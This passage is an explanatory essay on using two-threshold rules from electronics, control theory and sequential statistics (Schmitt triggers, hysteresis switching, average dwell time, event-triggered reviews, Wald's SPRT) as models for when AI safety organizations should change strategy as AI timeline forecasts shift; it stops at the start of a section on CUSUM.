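# Two-threshold rules from engineering and statistics as models for changing AI safety strategy

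## How two thresholds stop a noisy signal from causing repeated switching

AI safety is the field of research and policy that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Organizations in the field, and the foundations that fund them, have to plan around when AI will reach some high level of capability, such as doing all the work of a company's software engineers, but nobody knows when that will happen. An *AI timeline* is a forecast of when it will, ideally a probability distribution over possible dates.

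The right plan depends heavily on when advanced AI is forecast to arrive. Suppose an organization of thirty people can either build monitoring tools for the AI models due out next year or run a four-year program to train new researchers. If advanced AI arrives in three years, the trainees will finish too late to help. If it arrives in fifteen, the tools will be long obsolete, but the trainees will have a decade of work behind them. Moving most of the thirty people from one kind of work to the other is a *pivot*, a change of main strategy that uses up money and months of work and strains the trust of staff and partners who had planned around the old strategy.

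Forecasts of AI timelines keep changing. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland revised their three-month-old median dates for when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo moved his from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid 2030. In August, AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported timelines that were only slightly shorter again, using a substantially changed method. Suppose an organization did short-timeline work whenever Kokotajlo's median was less than three years away, and long-timeline work otherwise. It would have had to switch to short-timeline work in April, and to switch back if his median had soon moved a year further away.

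A *pivot rule* is a statement, written in advance, of what evidence would trigger a pivot and what would reverse it. The three-year rule is a poor one because a single line does both jobs. Electronic switches have the same defect, and engineers have long cured it with a *two-threshold rule*, which switches on when a signal passes one level and off only when the signal passes a different level. (Statisticians attack a related problem by adding up evidence until the total crosses a boundary.)

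### The Schmitt trigger

A comparator is a circuit that compares a signal voltage with a fixed reference voltage. Its output goes to one extreme when the signal is above the reference and to the other when the signal is below it. This works well for a clean signal that moves quickly, but real signals carry noise, small random variations that come from the sensor, the power supply or the comparator itself. As a noisy signal drifts through the reference, the noise moves it back and forth across it, and the output flips at every crossing, which engineers call *chattering*.

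Walker (2021), in *Solving Top Comparator Challenges*, deliberately made an ordinary comparator chatter by feeding it a noisy triangular wave, and stressed that the part was not defective. Chattering is worst with slow signals, such as battery voltages, because they spend the longest near the reference. If the comparator controls a power converter, chattering can repeatedly start up and shut down a whole system.

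Positive feedback prevents this repeated switching by returning part of the output to the input, which reinforces whatever switch has just happened. Texas Instruments' *Comparators what's all the chatter* (2013) compares this to the spring in a toggle switch, which snaps the lever over once it passes the middle. Without the spring, the contacts could hover halfway and spark. A comparator with this kind of feedback is called a *Schmitt trigger*, after Otto Schmitt, who devised it as a graduate student in the 1930s. He took the idea from squid nerves, which turn on at one level of input and off at another, as the Bakken Museum's *Schmitt Trigger* explains.

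A circuit with round numbers shows the mechanism. Let the comparator run on a 3 V supply, so that its output is either 3 V or 0 V, and let the reference be 1.5 V. Two resistors feed back one fifth of the difference between output and reference. In words, the formula that Toshiba gives for this circuit is:

threshold = reference + fraction fed back × (output − reference)

The threshold is 1.5 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.8 V when the output is at 3 V, and 1.5 − 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.2 V when the output is at 0 V.

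1. The signal starts low. In this version of the circuit a low signal gives a high output, so the output is 3 V and the threshold is 1.8 V. Call this state "off".
2. The signal climbs past 1.5 V and nothing happens. At 1.8 V the output drops to 0 V, and the device is "on".
3. That drop pulls the threshold down to 1.2 V. The signal, which had only just reached the line, is now 0.6 V clear of it.
4. The device turns off again only when the signal has fallen all the way to 1.2 V, and at that moment the threshold jumps back up to 1.8 V.

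At 1.5 V, the device may be on or off, depending on which threshold the signal reached last. This dependence of the present state on past states, as well as on the present signal, is *hysteresis*. The distance between the two thresholds, here 0.6 V, is the *gap*. These values are realistic. Texas Instruments' *Understanding Schmitt Triggers* (2011) lists example specifications for a 3 V supply with an upper threshold between 1.48 and 1.92 V and a lower one between 0.89 and 1.2 V.

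If the signal also carries noise that spans 0.5 V from lowest to highest, each reading can lie up to 0.25 V above or below the true level. In the table, the true level climbs steadily while the noise alternates between its two extremes.

| True level (V) | Reading (V) | One threshold, 1.5 V | Two thresholds, 1.8 V and 1.2 V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.45 | off | off |
| 1.3 | 1.05 | off | off |
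| 1.4 | 1.65 | on | off |
| 1.5 | 1.25 | off | off |
| 1.6 | 1.85 | on | on |
| 1.7 | 1.45 | off | on |
| 1.8 | 2.05 | on | on |
| 1.9 | 1.65 | on | on |

The single threshold produces five switches and the pair produces one. For the Schmitt trigger to chatter around a given true level, the noise has to raise the reading to 1.8 V and also lower it to 1.2 V, a total swing of at least 0.6 V. Noise of 0.5 V in each direction would swing the reading by a full volt, so the trigger would chatter too. The gap therefore has to exceed the whole spread of the noise, and a designer who underestimates the noise gets much less protection than the diagram suggests. Texas Instruments' *Comparator with Hysteresis Reference Design* (2013) demonstrates the effect by applying a noisy triangular wave to a comparator with thresholds of 2.3 and 2.7 V. The output changes several times at the threshold without hysteresis,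 but only once with it.

### What a wider gap costs

A wider gap between the thresholds lengthens the *detection delay*, the time between a real change in the signal and the resulting switch. If a clean signal rises by 0.1 V a minute, a device with a single threshold at 1.5 V switches three minutes before one whose upper threshold is 1.8 V.

Some real changes never register. Suppose a clean signal steps from 1.3 V to 1.7 V and stays there. A single threshold at 1.5 V catches the change, but the Schmitt trigger, if it was off, stays off indefinitely. Analog Devices' *Adding Extra Hysteresis to Comparators* (2005) states that the output responds only to an input change at least as large as the gap between the thresholds. The circuit cannot distinguish a small error from a small real change, so the gap makes it ignore both.

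To get around this, Texas Instruments suggests a capacitor that makes the shift in threshold temporary, so that the gap exists during the noisy crossing and then fades. This fails for a slowly changing input such as a battery voltage, because the gap fades before the signal has moved clear of the threshold. AI forecasts drift over years, so they seem more like the battery voltage. If the resemblance holds, a short grace period after a pivot would be a weak substitute for a lasting gap. Another remedy is to filter out noise before comparing the signal with the threshold. Filtering can leave the threshold where it was, but it delays the signal. Walker recommends using both hysteresis and filtering. For forecasts, filtering would mean averaging several forecasters, or several successive updates, before comparing the result with any threshold.

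The cost of switching can also justify a gap between the two thresholds, even when the signal is exact.

### Deadband, hysteresis and persistence condition

Three different devices have overlapping names. Toshiba calls the gap of a Schmitt trigger a "dead band", and ESPHome's *Thermostat Climate Controller*, the documentation for home-automation software, calls one of its hysteresis values "cool_deadband". A household thermostat is a good example for distinguishing the three devices because one unit may contain all of them.

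A *deadband* is a range of signal values, or of changes in the signal, to which a controller does not respond. A thermostat that controls both a furnace and an air conditioner might heat below 68 °F and cool above 73 °F. Between those temperatures it runs neither, whatever happened earlier, so a pure deadband needs no memory. *How to Set a Threshold on an ecobee Thermostat* gives 5 °F as the default minimum difference between the two set points.

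Hysteresis governs a single machine that is always either on or off. For example, a furnace might start when the room falls to 66 °F and stop when it reaches 70 °F. At 68 °F, the furnace is on if the room is warming from 66 °F and off if it is cooling from 70 °F. Analog Devices' *Curing Comparator Instability with Hysteresis* uses the home thermostat as its example and notes that a few degrees of hysteresis are enough to prevent needless cycling.

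A *persistence condition* requires the signal to stay past a threshold for a set time before the system switches. With a ten-minute condition, a cold draft from an open front door does not start the furnace if the room warms up again after two minutes. Some heating systems use a similar rule. For example, a thermostat from Cielo engages the second stage of a compressor only after the first has run for a chosen number of minutes. The same thermostat has minimum on and off times, which are examples of a *minimum stay*, a period after a switch during which the system cannot switch again.

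Hysteresis prevents repeated switching from small errors of any duration, while a persistence condition filters out brief errors of any size. Suppose a furnace turns on at 66 °F and off at 70 °F. A draft that cools the sensor to 60 °F for two minutes will start the furnace unless a persistence condition prevents it. If the room instead wavers half a degree either side of 66 °F, for 15 minutes at a time, a furnace with a single threshold will switch repeatedly even with a ten-minute persistence condition. With hysteresis, the furnace will stay on because the room never comes near 70 °F. Designers can combine the two methods with each other and with a deadband. One thermostat manual on Manuals.online has separate entries for a deadband of 3 °F, a first-stage differential, and a minimum off time of five minutes that protects the compressor.

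The distinction matters for an organization because its staff are always working on something, whereas a thermostat can leave both heating and cooling off when the temperature is within its deadband. Under a two-threshold rule, the organization keeps its current strategy while the forecast lies between the two thresholds.

### From circuit to pivot rule

The parts of the circuit line up with the parts of a pivot rule as follows. The percentages are only illustrations.

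| In the Schmitt trigger | In a pivot rule |
|---|---|
| Signal: the input voltage | A forecast reduced to one number, such as the probability that advanced AI arrives within five years |
| Noise | Revisions that do not reflect any change in the outlook for AI |
| Upper threshold: 1.8 V | The probability that triggers a pivot to short-timeline work, say 60% |
| Lower threshold: 1.2 V | The probability that triggers a pivot back, say 35% |
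| State: on or off | The strategy that the organization has adopted |
| Output: 3 V or 0 V | Where its staff and money actually go |
| Positive feedback | The clause that says which threshold applies after each pivot |

Under such a rule, two organizations could see the same forecast of 50% and pursue different strategies without either being mistaken, if one had last seen 60% and the other 35%.

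This mapping is a hypothesis based on electronics, and there appears to be no published study of a formal two-threshold pivot rule at an AI safety organization. The hypothesis holds only if forecasts recross the threshold, as a noisy voltage does. A forecast that moved in only one direction would cross a single threshold once, and the gap between two thresholds would only add delay. The AI Futures Project's two 2026 updates both moved towards earlier dates, so by themselves they aren't evidence of repeated switching, although the group began the April update with a reminder that it had promised to update in both directions.

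The noise would also have to be something an organization can recognize and roughly measure, and the 2026 updates are more encouraging on this point. AI Futures Project named a new version of its main benchmark as one reason for the April shift, alongside results from newly released models. In August it clarified that its forecasts now assume AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no slowdown imposed by governments. A changed benchmark or definition can move the published date without any change in the outlook for AI, and readers can at least see that the change was made. But a better benchmark may also correct an old error, in which case the revision is real information, and no instrument can distinguish the two cases.

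The last two rows of the table omit another difference between a Schmitt trigger and an organization. The trigger's output serves as its memory and changes the threshold in a fraction of a second. An organization can adopt a new strategy in an afternoon but need a year to reassign its staff, and its threshold changes only if the board follows the rule it wrote down.

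## Control theory: the width of the gap, delay, and choosing among several plans

A gap wider than the noise stops a Schmitt trigger from chattering, because the noise in a voltage stays within limits around a true level. A forecast can also wander, because each new piece of evidence moves the median date from wherever it last stood and nothing pulls it back. Given enough time, such a path, called a random walk, will cross any pair of thresholds again and again, however far apart they are. A wider gap only makes the crossings rarer. Control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering a system by responding to measurements, can be used to work out how much rarer. It also covers slow responses and choices among more than two plans.

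### How the gap sets the number of switches

Suppose that a forecast is as likely to move up as down, and let *s*, its volatility, be the standard deviation of its change over one year. An organization applies a two-threshold rule with a gap of *w* for *T* years. If the forecast starts near the thresholds, and *w* is small compared with *s*√*T*, then

expected number of switches ≈ *s* × √(2*T*/π) ÷ *w*

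After each switch, the forecast has to travel one full gap to the opposite threshold before the next switch. Upward and downward moves are equally likely, so flipping every downward trip upside down doesn't change the odds. The trips then join end to end into a single random walk, and the number of switches is the number of gap-widths between its start and its highest point. The highest point after *T* years averages *s*√(2*T*/π), and dividing by *w* gives the formula. The count also reflects how long the forecast stays near the thresholds, which mathematicians call local time. *A Note on the sharp $L^p$-Covergence rate of Upcrossings* (2014) works out how quickly the count, multiplied by the gap, converges to local time as the gap shrinks.

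For example, suppose a forecasting site updates a median date every day, with a volatility of 12 months. That isn't extreme, since both forecasters in the AI Futures Project's April update moved their medians by more than a year in one quarter. An organization pivots to short-timeline work when the median falls to January 2032 and back when it rises to May 2032, so the gap is four months. Over four years, √(2*T*/π) is 1.6, and the expected number of switches is 12 × 1.6 ÷ 4, or 4.8. This number is inversely proportional to the gap, so it is 2.4 with a gap of eight months and 9.6 with a gap of two months.

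Individual outcomes vary widely around these averages. With the eight-month gap and a forecast that starts midway between the thresholds, the organization has a 13% chance of never switching in the four years and the same chance of switching five or more times. So switching once or twice is weak evidence of whether the gap was well chosen.

Quadrupling the number of years only doubles the number of switches, because the forecast tends to drift away from the thresholds and stay away. The formula assumes that someone monitors the forecast continuously. An organization that checks it once a quarter will see it move by about six months between readings and will miss many of the brief crossings in between.

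The formula needs a calendar date. A rule based on the years remaining, like the three-year rule that opened the discussion of pivot rules, drifts because the time left shrinks by a year every year even if nobody revises the date.

A stricter limit applies if the signal is the probability that advanced AI arrives by a fixed date. A forecaster who revises only in response to real news should expect tomorrow's probability to equal today's, on average. Starting from 35%, the chance of ever reaching 60% is therefore at most 35/60, or 58%, since otherwise the average future value would exceed 35%. After each fall back to 35%, the chance of another climb to 60% has the same limit. The expected number of climbs is therefore at most 0.58 + 0.34 + 0.20 and so on, which adds up to 1.4 however long the organization waits. The chance of four or more climbs is at most 12%, so an organization that saw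 four would have good reason to suspect that much of the movement was noise.

### What delay does

Everything so far assumes that a switch takes effect at once. A furnace with a long duct shows the effect of a delay. Suppose the furnace starts when the room cools to 66 °F and stops when it warms to 70 °F, and the room warms or cools by 0.2 °F a minute. Heat takes ten minutes to reach the room and keeps arriving for ten minutes after the furnace stops.

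The room cools to 66 °F and the furnace starts, but the temperature falls to 64 °F before the first heat arrives. The room then warms for 30 minutes until it reaches 70 °F. The furnace stops, but the heat already in the duct warms the room to 72 °F. The room cools for another 30 minutes, back to 66 °F, and the cycle repeats. The delay doubles the temperature swing from 4 °F to 8 °F and the length of the cycle from 40 minutes to 80. Hysteresis can't remove the swing caused by the delay. Even with no gap between the thresholds, the temperature would still swing by 4 °F every 40 minutes, which is four times the 10-minute delay.

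Tong, Grussler and Chong (2025), in *Self-sustained oscillations in discrete-time relay feedback systems*, proved a more general version for a relay with no gap. They considered stable systems in which the effect of a single push is greatest at the start and then fades. If the system responds immediately, it cannot sustain an oscillation with one peak per cycle. If it responds after a delay of *d* steps, and the effect fades ever more slowly, any such cycle at least as long as the delay must last between 2*d* and 4*d* + 2 steps. *Unimodal self-oscillations and their sign-symmetry for discrete-time relay feedback systems* (2026) extends the analysis to relays with a deadband, where the delay also limits the length of the cycle.

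*Backlash Identification in Two-Mass Systems by Delayed Relay Feedback* (2018) describes the overshoot in an experiment on a geared motor with relay thresholds at plus and minus 0.1 radians per second. Because of the delay in the control system, the relay switched at plus and minus 0.2, and the motor settled into a steady cycle. Delayed relays also occur in nature, and *Dynamics of a time-delayed relay system* (2023) traces one of the standard models to experiments on the reflex that narrows the pupil in bright light.

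Suppose an organization that tests AI models needs a year to rehire. It decides to expand its testing team when the backlog reaches 30 requests, and to shrink the team when the backlog falls to 20. With the small team the backlog grows by one request a month, and with the large team it shrinks by one. By the time the new testers start work, the backlog has risen from 30 to 42. They take 22 months to bring it down to 20, when the organization decides to move them elsewhere. That takes another year, and the backlog falls to 8 before it starts to rise. The thresholds are ten requests apart, but the backlog swings by 34, and a full cycle lasts more than five years.

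One remedy is to act on a prediction of where the system will be when the action takes effect. *Stabilization of Linear Switched Systems with Long Constant Input Delay* (2025) proves that such a controller can stabilize a system that switches between several modes, if each mode lasts longer than a certain minimum. The testing organization could similarly count the testers it has hired who haven't started yet.

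A cycle like this needs feedback: the organization's actions must change the signal it is watching. Hiring changes the backlog, but the work of thirty people hardly changes when advanced AI arrives. A large funder may be more like the furnace if it reacts to shortages of researchers that its own earlier grants are about to fill.

Delay harms a small organization that follows forecasts in a different way, because the forecast may reach the opposite threshold before the new staff arrive. If rehiring takes a year and the forecast has a volatility of 12 months, the chance of this is 74% with a gap of four months, 32% with a gap of 12 months, and 5% with a gap of two years. A gap that is wide compared with the noise in a single update can therefore be far too narrow for the amount the forecast moves during a pivot.

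### Choosing among several plans

Organizations usually have more than two plans, and one number may not be enough to choose among them. Control engineers have a similar problem when they don't know which of several models describes the machine they are controlling. In *supervisory control*, each candidate model has a controller designed for it, and a supervisor selects which controller runs.

The supervisor scores all the models at once by comparing their predictions with what the machine does. *Hysteresis switching* keeps the current controller until another model's error is smaller than the current model's by a set margin. Without the margin, the supervisor could switch constantly between two controllers whose models have similar errors. Hespanha, Liberzon and Morse (2003), in *Hysteresis-based switching algorithms for supervisory control of uncertain systems*, credit the method to Middleton,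 Goodwin, Hill and Mayne in 1988 and to Morse, Mayne and Goodwin in 1992. The early version used a fixed difference in error as the margin, while the 2003 paper uses a ratio.

Suppose an organization has three models of AI progress, in which advanced AI arrives around 2028, 2033 or 2045, and a plan for each. Each model also makes predictions that anyone can soon check, such as next year's benchmark results. A model's score is the sum of its squared errors, with old errors gradually losing weight, plus a small constant that keeps the score above zero. If the margin, *h*, is 0.5, the organization changes plans only when the current model's score is at least 1.5 times a rival's. If the current model has a score of 6, for example, a rival needs a score of 4 or less. After a change, the organization returns to the old plan only if the old model beats the new one by the same ratio, so each pair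 of models has a two-threshold rule.

Hespanha and colleagues proved a limit on the number of switches among *m* candidates:

switches ≤ 1 + *m* + [*m* ÷ ln(1 + *h*)] × ln(final score of any one candidate ÷ lowest initial score)

The scores in this formula must change continuously, never fall, and start above zero. Scores that give old errors less weight over time can fall, but multiplying them all by the same growing factor stops them from falling and preserves their ratios, which are all the switching rule depends on. The proof limits how often the supervisor can return to the same model. Between returns, that model's score must grow by a factor of at least 1 + *h*, and the best candidate's score limits how often this can happen. So if one model keeps predicting well, the supervisor can't keep switching.

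How strong the guarantee is depends on how good the candidates are. When one model is exactly right and there is no noise, switching stops in finite time. With bounded noise, switching may continue forever, but after an initial allowance of switches the average time between them is at least

ln(1 + *h*) ÷ (*r* × *m*)

where *r* is the rate at which old errors lose weight. With three candidates, a margin of 1 (so that a rival must halve the current score) and errors that lose about 10% of their weight a year, this comes to 2.3 years. Six candidates would cut it to 1.2 years. Considering more scenarios therefore has a price, which an organization can offset with a larger margin or a longer memory. These figures are worst cases, and switching may well be much rarer.

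More noise raises the initial allowance of switches but not their long-run rate, because the formula for the average interval between switches doesn't include the size of the noise. The designer therefore doesn't need to know how large the noise is. When the margin is a ratio, noise that inflates every score also widens the difference that a rival plan needs. A Schmitt trigger lacks this protection because its gap is a fixed number of volts.

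In AI forecasting, though, probably none of the candidate models is exactly right. When every model differed somewhat from the real machine, Hespanha and colleagues could no longer deduce an average interval between switches. They proved only that the system's signals stay bounded if the mismatch is small enough. If AI progress departed further and further from all three models, every score would grow, and so would the limit on switches. Switching among three bad models wouldn't help much, so it would be better to add a fourth.

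The classical theory also gives little information about how long the supervisor needs to find the right controller. *Online Learning for Supervisory Switching Control* (Sun and Jadbabaie, 2026) supplies a bound on this time. Its algorithm runs one controller at a time for a fixed trial period and scores it on whether the system stays stable and whether the controller's model fits the data. It then picks the controller with the highest average score, after adding a bonus for controllers it has rarely tried. With *N* candidates, it finds the right one with high probability in a number of steps that grows as *N* log² *N*, while Sun and Jadbabaie's earlier method needed on the order of *N*² steps.

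However, the algorithm has to run some bad controllers. A single trial may have only a 40% chance of catching a destabilizing controller, so the algorithm may need several trials, and in the worst case the disturbance grows exponentially with the number of trials. An organization can avoid this problem when testing forecasts, because it can score the 2045 model without adopting the 2045 plan. But somebody has to run a training program to find out whether it produces good researchers.

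Sudden news is another difficulty. *Stabilization of jump-diffusion stochastic differential equations by hysteresis switching* (Liang and Guo, 2025) studies systems subject to both continuous noise and abrupt jumps. In each state, at least one controller must be able to steer the system toward the target, but not every controller has to be able to stabilize it alone. Under the paper's conditions, the number of switches is finite with probability one. One of these conditions is that no jump carries the system across the boundary of the region in which the current controller operates, and without it chattering can return. AI forecasts do make such jumps. The April revisions of more than a year would have crossed a gap of four or eight months in one step.

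### Minimum stay and average dwell time

Hysteresis limits switching indirectly, by requiring the signal to cross the gap between two thresholds, while a minimum stay, like the thermostat's minimum off time, limits it directly. Such a limit is useful because rapid switching among controllers can make a system unstable even when each controller works well alone. Similarly, two research plans might each succeed if the organization followed one of them for three years, but produce little if staff switched between them every six months.

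The weakness of a fixed minimum stay is that the system is stuck with the new controller even if it turns out to be bad. Hespanha and colleagues point out that performance may become unacceptable before the next switch is allowed, and that some nonlinear systems can even diverge to infinity in that time.

Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, proposed a looser limit. In any period of length *L*, the number of switches may be at most

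*N*₀ + *L* ÷ τ

where τ is the *average dwell time* and *N*₀, the *chatter bound*, is an allowance for bursts. They proved that switching among stable linear systems is safe for any chatter bound, as long as the average dwell time is long enough. They also showed that hysteresis switching with a ratio as its margin can keep to such a limit in the presence of noise. Earlier proofs had relied on switching eventually coming to a stop, which noise usually prevents.

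With an average dwell time of two years and an allowance of two, an organization could pivot at most twice in any one year and at most five times in any six. It could reverse a bad pivot after three months, but that would use up its allowance, and it would have to wait before pivoting again. A fixed minimum stay of two years would keep it on the bad plan for that long.

The average dwell time has to be long enough for the system to recover from each switch. *Hybrid Control of ADT Switched Linear Systems subject to Actuator Saturation* (2026) gives a standard sufficient condition, based on a measure of how far the system is from where it should be. If a switch can multiply that measure by at most μ, and the measure shrinks at a rate λ between switches, an average dwell time of ln(μ) ÷ λ is enough. As a rough example, if a pivot doubles the amount of stalled work, and the organization clears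 it at a rate of 50% a year, the average interval should be at least ln(2) ÷ 0.5 years, or about 17 months. Few organizations could measure either number well, but even a rough estimate would show whether an annual pivot is plausible.

*Adaptive Control* (2024), a textbook, presents a minimum stay and hysteresis as standard ways to avoid chattering and mentions that they can work together.

### Reviews on fixed dates and reviews triggered by events

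An organization could reconsider its strategy every January, or whenever the forecast has moved far enough from the date its plan assumes. Engineers call these approaches periodic and event-triggered control.

*Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems* (Åström and Bernhardsson, 1999) compares two controllers that try to keep a random walk near zero. The periodic controller acts at equal intervals of length *h*. The event-triggered controller instantly resets the walk to zero whenever it reaches a distance *d* from zero in either direction. When the volatility is 1, the average time between resets is *d*², so setting *d*² equal to *h* makes both controllers act equally often on average. The mean squared distance from zero is then *h*/6 with event triggering and about 0.79*h* with periodic control, which is 4.7 times as large. Part of event triggering's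 advantage comes from the instant reset, since the periodic controller applies a steady correction instead. If both controllers reset the walk instantly, the ratio is 3.

In strategy, the walk could represent the difference between the median forecast and the date that the plan assumes, again with a volatility of 12 months. If an organization updates its plan every January, the root-mean-square difference will be 8.5 months. If it instead updates whenever the difference reaches 12 months, it will still update once a year on average, but the root-mean-square difference will be only 4.9 months. An organization that updates every January will sometimes do so when the difference is trivial, and in other years will leave a large difference in place for months.

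The result also holds beyond this simple case. Åström and Bernhardsson found a larger advantage in unstable systems, where deviations grow on their own. *Optimal sampling and performance comparison of periodic and event based impulse control* (2012) reports that event triggering also performs better for a class of second-order systems, which need two numbers, such as position and speed, to describe their state. All these comparisons count how often the controller acts but leave out the effort of monitoring. The controller in the 1999 random walk also observes the true position. With a noisy forecast, some reviews would be triggered by noise rather than real change.

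Pure event triggering also allows two actions in quick succession. Henningsson and Cervin (2006), in *Event-Based Control over Networks*, therefore added a minimum wait after each action and compared this design with a periodic controller that acted at the end of every such wait. For a random walk, the event-triggered controller had about 20% less variance and went 62% longer between actions. When they tuned it to match the periodic controller's variance, it needed 64% fewer actions. Of these designs, this is the closest to a pivot rule with a minimum stay. The design depends on a good estimate of volatility. If the signal moves much more than the designer expected, it will nearly always be past the threshold when the wait ends, and the controller will act about as often as a periodic one.

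Event triggering can do worse than fixed dates when many agents must coordinate. *Time- versus event-triggered consensus of a single-integrator multi-agent system* (Meister, Aurzada and colleagues, 2023) studies a group of agents that try to stay in agreement while each drifts at random. Each agent watches its own position and broadcasts to the others when it passes its threshold, so that the group can get back into agreement. Beyond a certain number of agents, fixed dates do better at the same average rate of communication. *Shared Network Effects in Time- versus Event-Triggered Consensus* (Meister, Dürr and Allgöwer, 2022) finds that heavy use of a shared communication channel can also make event triggering the worse choice. A single organization resembles the 1999 case more closely, but a coalition of many funders with a common plan might do better with fixed dates.

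Engineers also use a compromise, periodic event-triggered control, in which the controller checks at fixed times whether the signal has passed the trigger, and acts only if it has. The review *From Asymptotic to Designer-Assigned-Time Control* (2026) notes that this removes the need for constant watching and guarantees a minimum time between actions, although the designer still has to work out how far apart the checks can safely be. Åström and Bernhardsson found that checking at intervals works almost as well as constant watching if the checks are much more frequent than the actions. Quarterly checks would easily meet that condition for an organization that expects to pivot every five years, but not for one that expects to every six months.

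## Sequential statistics: how much evidence to collect before deciding

An organization that checks its signal every quarter still has to decide how many quarters of evidence justify changing strategy. One surprising benchmark result isn't enough, but waiting ten years for more would take too long. Sequential statistical methods add up evidence as it arrives and stop when the total is large enough.

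Suppose the organization wants to know whether AI progress is on a slow path or a fast one. Each quarter it computes a progress index from new benchmark results. The readings are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Their mean is 0 on the slow path and 1 on the fast path, so a reading of 0.7 could easily come from either.

### The log-likelihood ratio

The *log-likelihood ratio* of a reading is the natural logarithm of how much more probable the reading is under one hypothesis than under another. Say the first reading is 1.3. At that point the normal curve has a height of 0.381 if the mean is 1 and 0.171 if the mean is 0, so the reading is 2.23 times as probable on the fast path. The logarithm of 2.23 is 0.8. For these two means there is a shortcut:

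log-likelihood ratio = reading − 0.5

A reading above 0.5 is therefore evidence for the fast path, and one below 0.5 is evidence for the slow path. The likelihood ratios of independent readings multiply, so their logarithms add.

The ratio also shows how far to revise a probability, because it multiplies the odds. After a reading of 1.3, someone who gave the fast path a 50% chance should move to 69%, and someone who gave it 20% should move to 36%.

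### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*, or SPRT, published in 1945, keeps a running sum of log-likelihood ratios, starting from zero. After each observation there are three possibilities:

- If the sum is at least ln((1−β)/α), the test stops and accepts the fast path.
- If the sum is at most ln(β/(1−α)), the test stops and accepts the slow path.
- Otherwise, the organization waits for another observation.

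Here α is the intended chance of accepting the fast path when the slow one is true, and β is the intended chance of accepting the slow path when the fast one is true. If both are 5%, the boundaries are ln 19 and −ln 19, or about ±2.94. Suppose the readings are 1.3, −0.2, 1.9, 0.4, 1.6 and 1.5. The running sum is then 0.8, 0.1, 1.5, 1.4, 2.5 and 3.5. It passes 2.94 in the sixth quarter, so the test accepts the fast path. An organization that thinks a needless pivot is worse than a missed one could set α at 5% and β at 20%, which moves the boundaries to 2.77 and −1.56.

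The average length of the test follows from the average evidence per reading. On the fast path each reading adds 0.5 on average. The test ends at 2.94 in 95% of cases and at −2.94 in the other 5%, so the average final sum is 0.9 × 2.94, or 2.65. Dividing by 0.5 gives 5.3 quarters, and the slow path gives the same answer by symmetry. A test with a sample size fixed in advance needs (1.645 + 1.645)², or 10.8, which rounds up to 11 quarters. (A standard normal variable exceeds 1.645 with a probability of 5%.)

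This arithmetic assumes that the sum lands exactly on a boundary, but the sum can overshoot, as it did in the example when the last reading carried it to 3.5. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, explain that Wald's boundaries therefore guarantee only that the two error rates add up to no more than α + β, here 10%, and not that each rate stays within its own limit. Moving the boundaries out to ±ln 20, or about ±3.00, would guarantee that each rate is at most 5%.

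For normal data, overshoot mostly makes the test more cautious than intended. With David Siegmund's correction, which Fischer and Ramdas recommend where it applies, the true error rates in this example come to about 3% and the average length to 6.7 quarters. A fixed-sample test with equally low error rates would need 15 quarters, so the SPRT still takes less than half as long on average.

In 1948 Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that, among all tests with error rates at least as low as its own, the SPRT has the smallest average sample size, whichever hypothesis is true. This result requires the observations to be independent and identically distributed under both hypotheses (Bartroff and Tartakovsky 2024, *Beyond boundaries*). Successive AI forecasts would not meet this condition, because they share data and methods. Tze Leung Lai showed in 1981 that the SPRT can be nearly optimal even for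 dependent data, if the error rates are very small and the average evidence per observation approaches a constant quickly enough.

The theorem also covers only the two stated hypotheses. If the true mean is 0.5, the sum tends neither to rise nor to fall. The test then lasts 8.7 quarters on average, again ignoring overshoot, and accepts each path half the time. Some runs last much longer, so people who use sequential tests, including in clinical trial monitoring, often set a maximum sample size.

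The organization also does not have to check the sum after every observation. Gary Lorden proved in 1983 that, as the error rates become very small, a test with at most three looks at the data can match the SPRT's average sample size. Two looks are enough if the SPRT would take equally long under both hypotheses, as it does here. The organization takes the first look slightly later than the SPRT's average finishing time, and the test almost always ends there. Error rates of 5% are not very small, so this result is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a board loses little by meeting twice a year instead of every month.

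Lorden also extended the SPRT to more than two hypotheses. For example, the hypotheses could be that advanced AI arrives around 2028, 2033 or 2045. The extended test stops when the evidence favors one hypothesis over each of the others by a set margin. This resembles hysteresis switching among several controllers, except that the test chooses only once.

An organization can also use likelihood ratios to test a forecaster. Suppose two forecasters give probabilities each quarter for the same event, such as a model passing a benchmark score. If the fast-path forecaster says 60%, the slow-path forecaster says 30%, and the event happens, the likelihood ratio is 2. If it doesn't happen, the ratio is 40/70, or 0.57. The organization multiplies the ratios from each quarter and rejects the slow-path forecaster if the product ever reaches 20.

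If the slow-path forecaster's probabilities are correct, the chance of this ever happening is at most 1 in 20, however many quarters go by. This is because the product starts at 1 and on average stays there, and the same reasoning limited how often a probability could climb from 35% to 60%. Fischer and Ramdas point out that such a test remains valid when each new probability takes account of everything that has happened so far, so the events don't have to be independent.

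### Why the SPRT is not a Schmitt trigger

The SPRT and the Schmitt trigger both have an upper and a lower threshold, but the Schmitt trigger compares them with the current reading, while the SPRT compares them with accumulated evidence. Suppose the index reads 0.9 for eight quarters in a row. A Schmitt trigger with an upper threshold of 1.5 never switches on. The SPRT's sum grows by 0.4 a quarter and reaches 3.2 in the eighth, when the test accepts the fast path. A single reading of 2 would switch the trigger on at once but raise the SPRT's sum only to 1.5, which is too low for the test to accept the fast path.

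Unlike a Schmitt trigger, which is always either on or off, an SPRT gives no decision while its sum lies between its boundaries, so the organization needs a default strategy in the meantime.

The SPRT also stops for good once it reaches a decision, because it assumes the truth is fixed. An organization could keep adding evidence after that, but this works badly if the truth changes. After 20 quarters on the slow path, the sum would be around −10. If AI progress then moved to the fast path, the sum would rise by about 0.5 a quarter and take about 20 more quarters just to get back to zero.

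An organization that keeps a running sum of evidence should add only new evidence, such as benchmark results, and not successive forecasts. A forecaster who reports a 60% chance of advanced AI within five years has already combined years of evidence into that number, so adding up such forecasts would count the same evidence many times. The organization can instead apply a probability threshold directly to the latest forecast.

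### CUSUM: detecting a change

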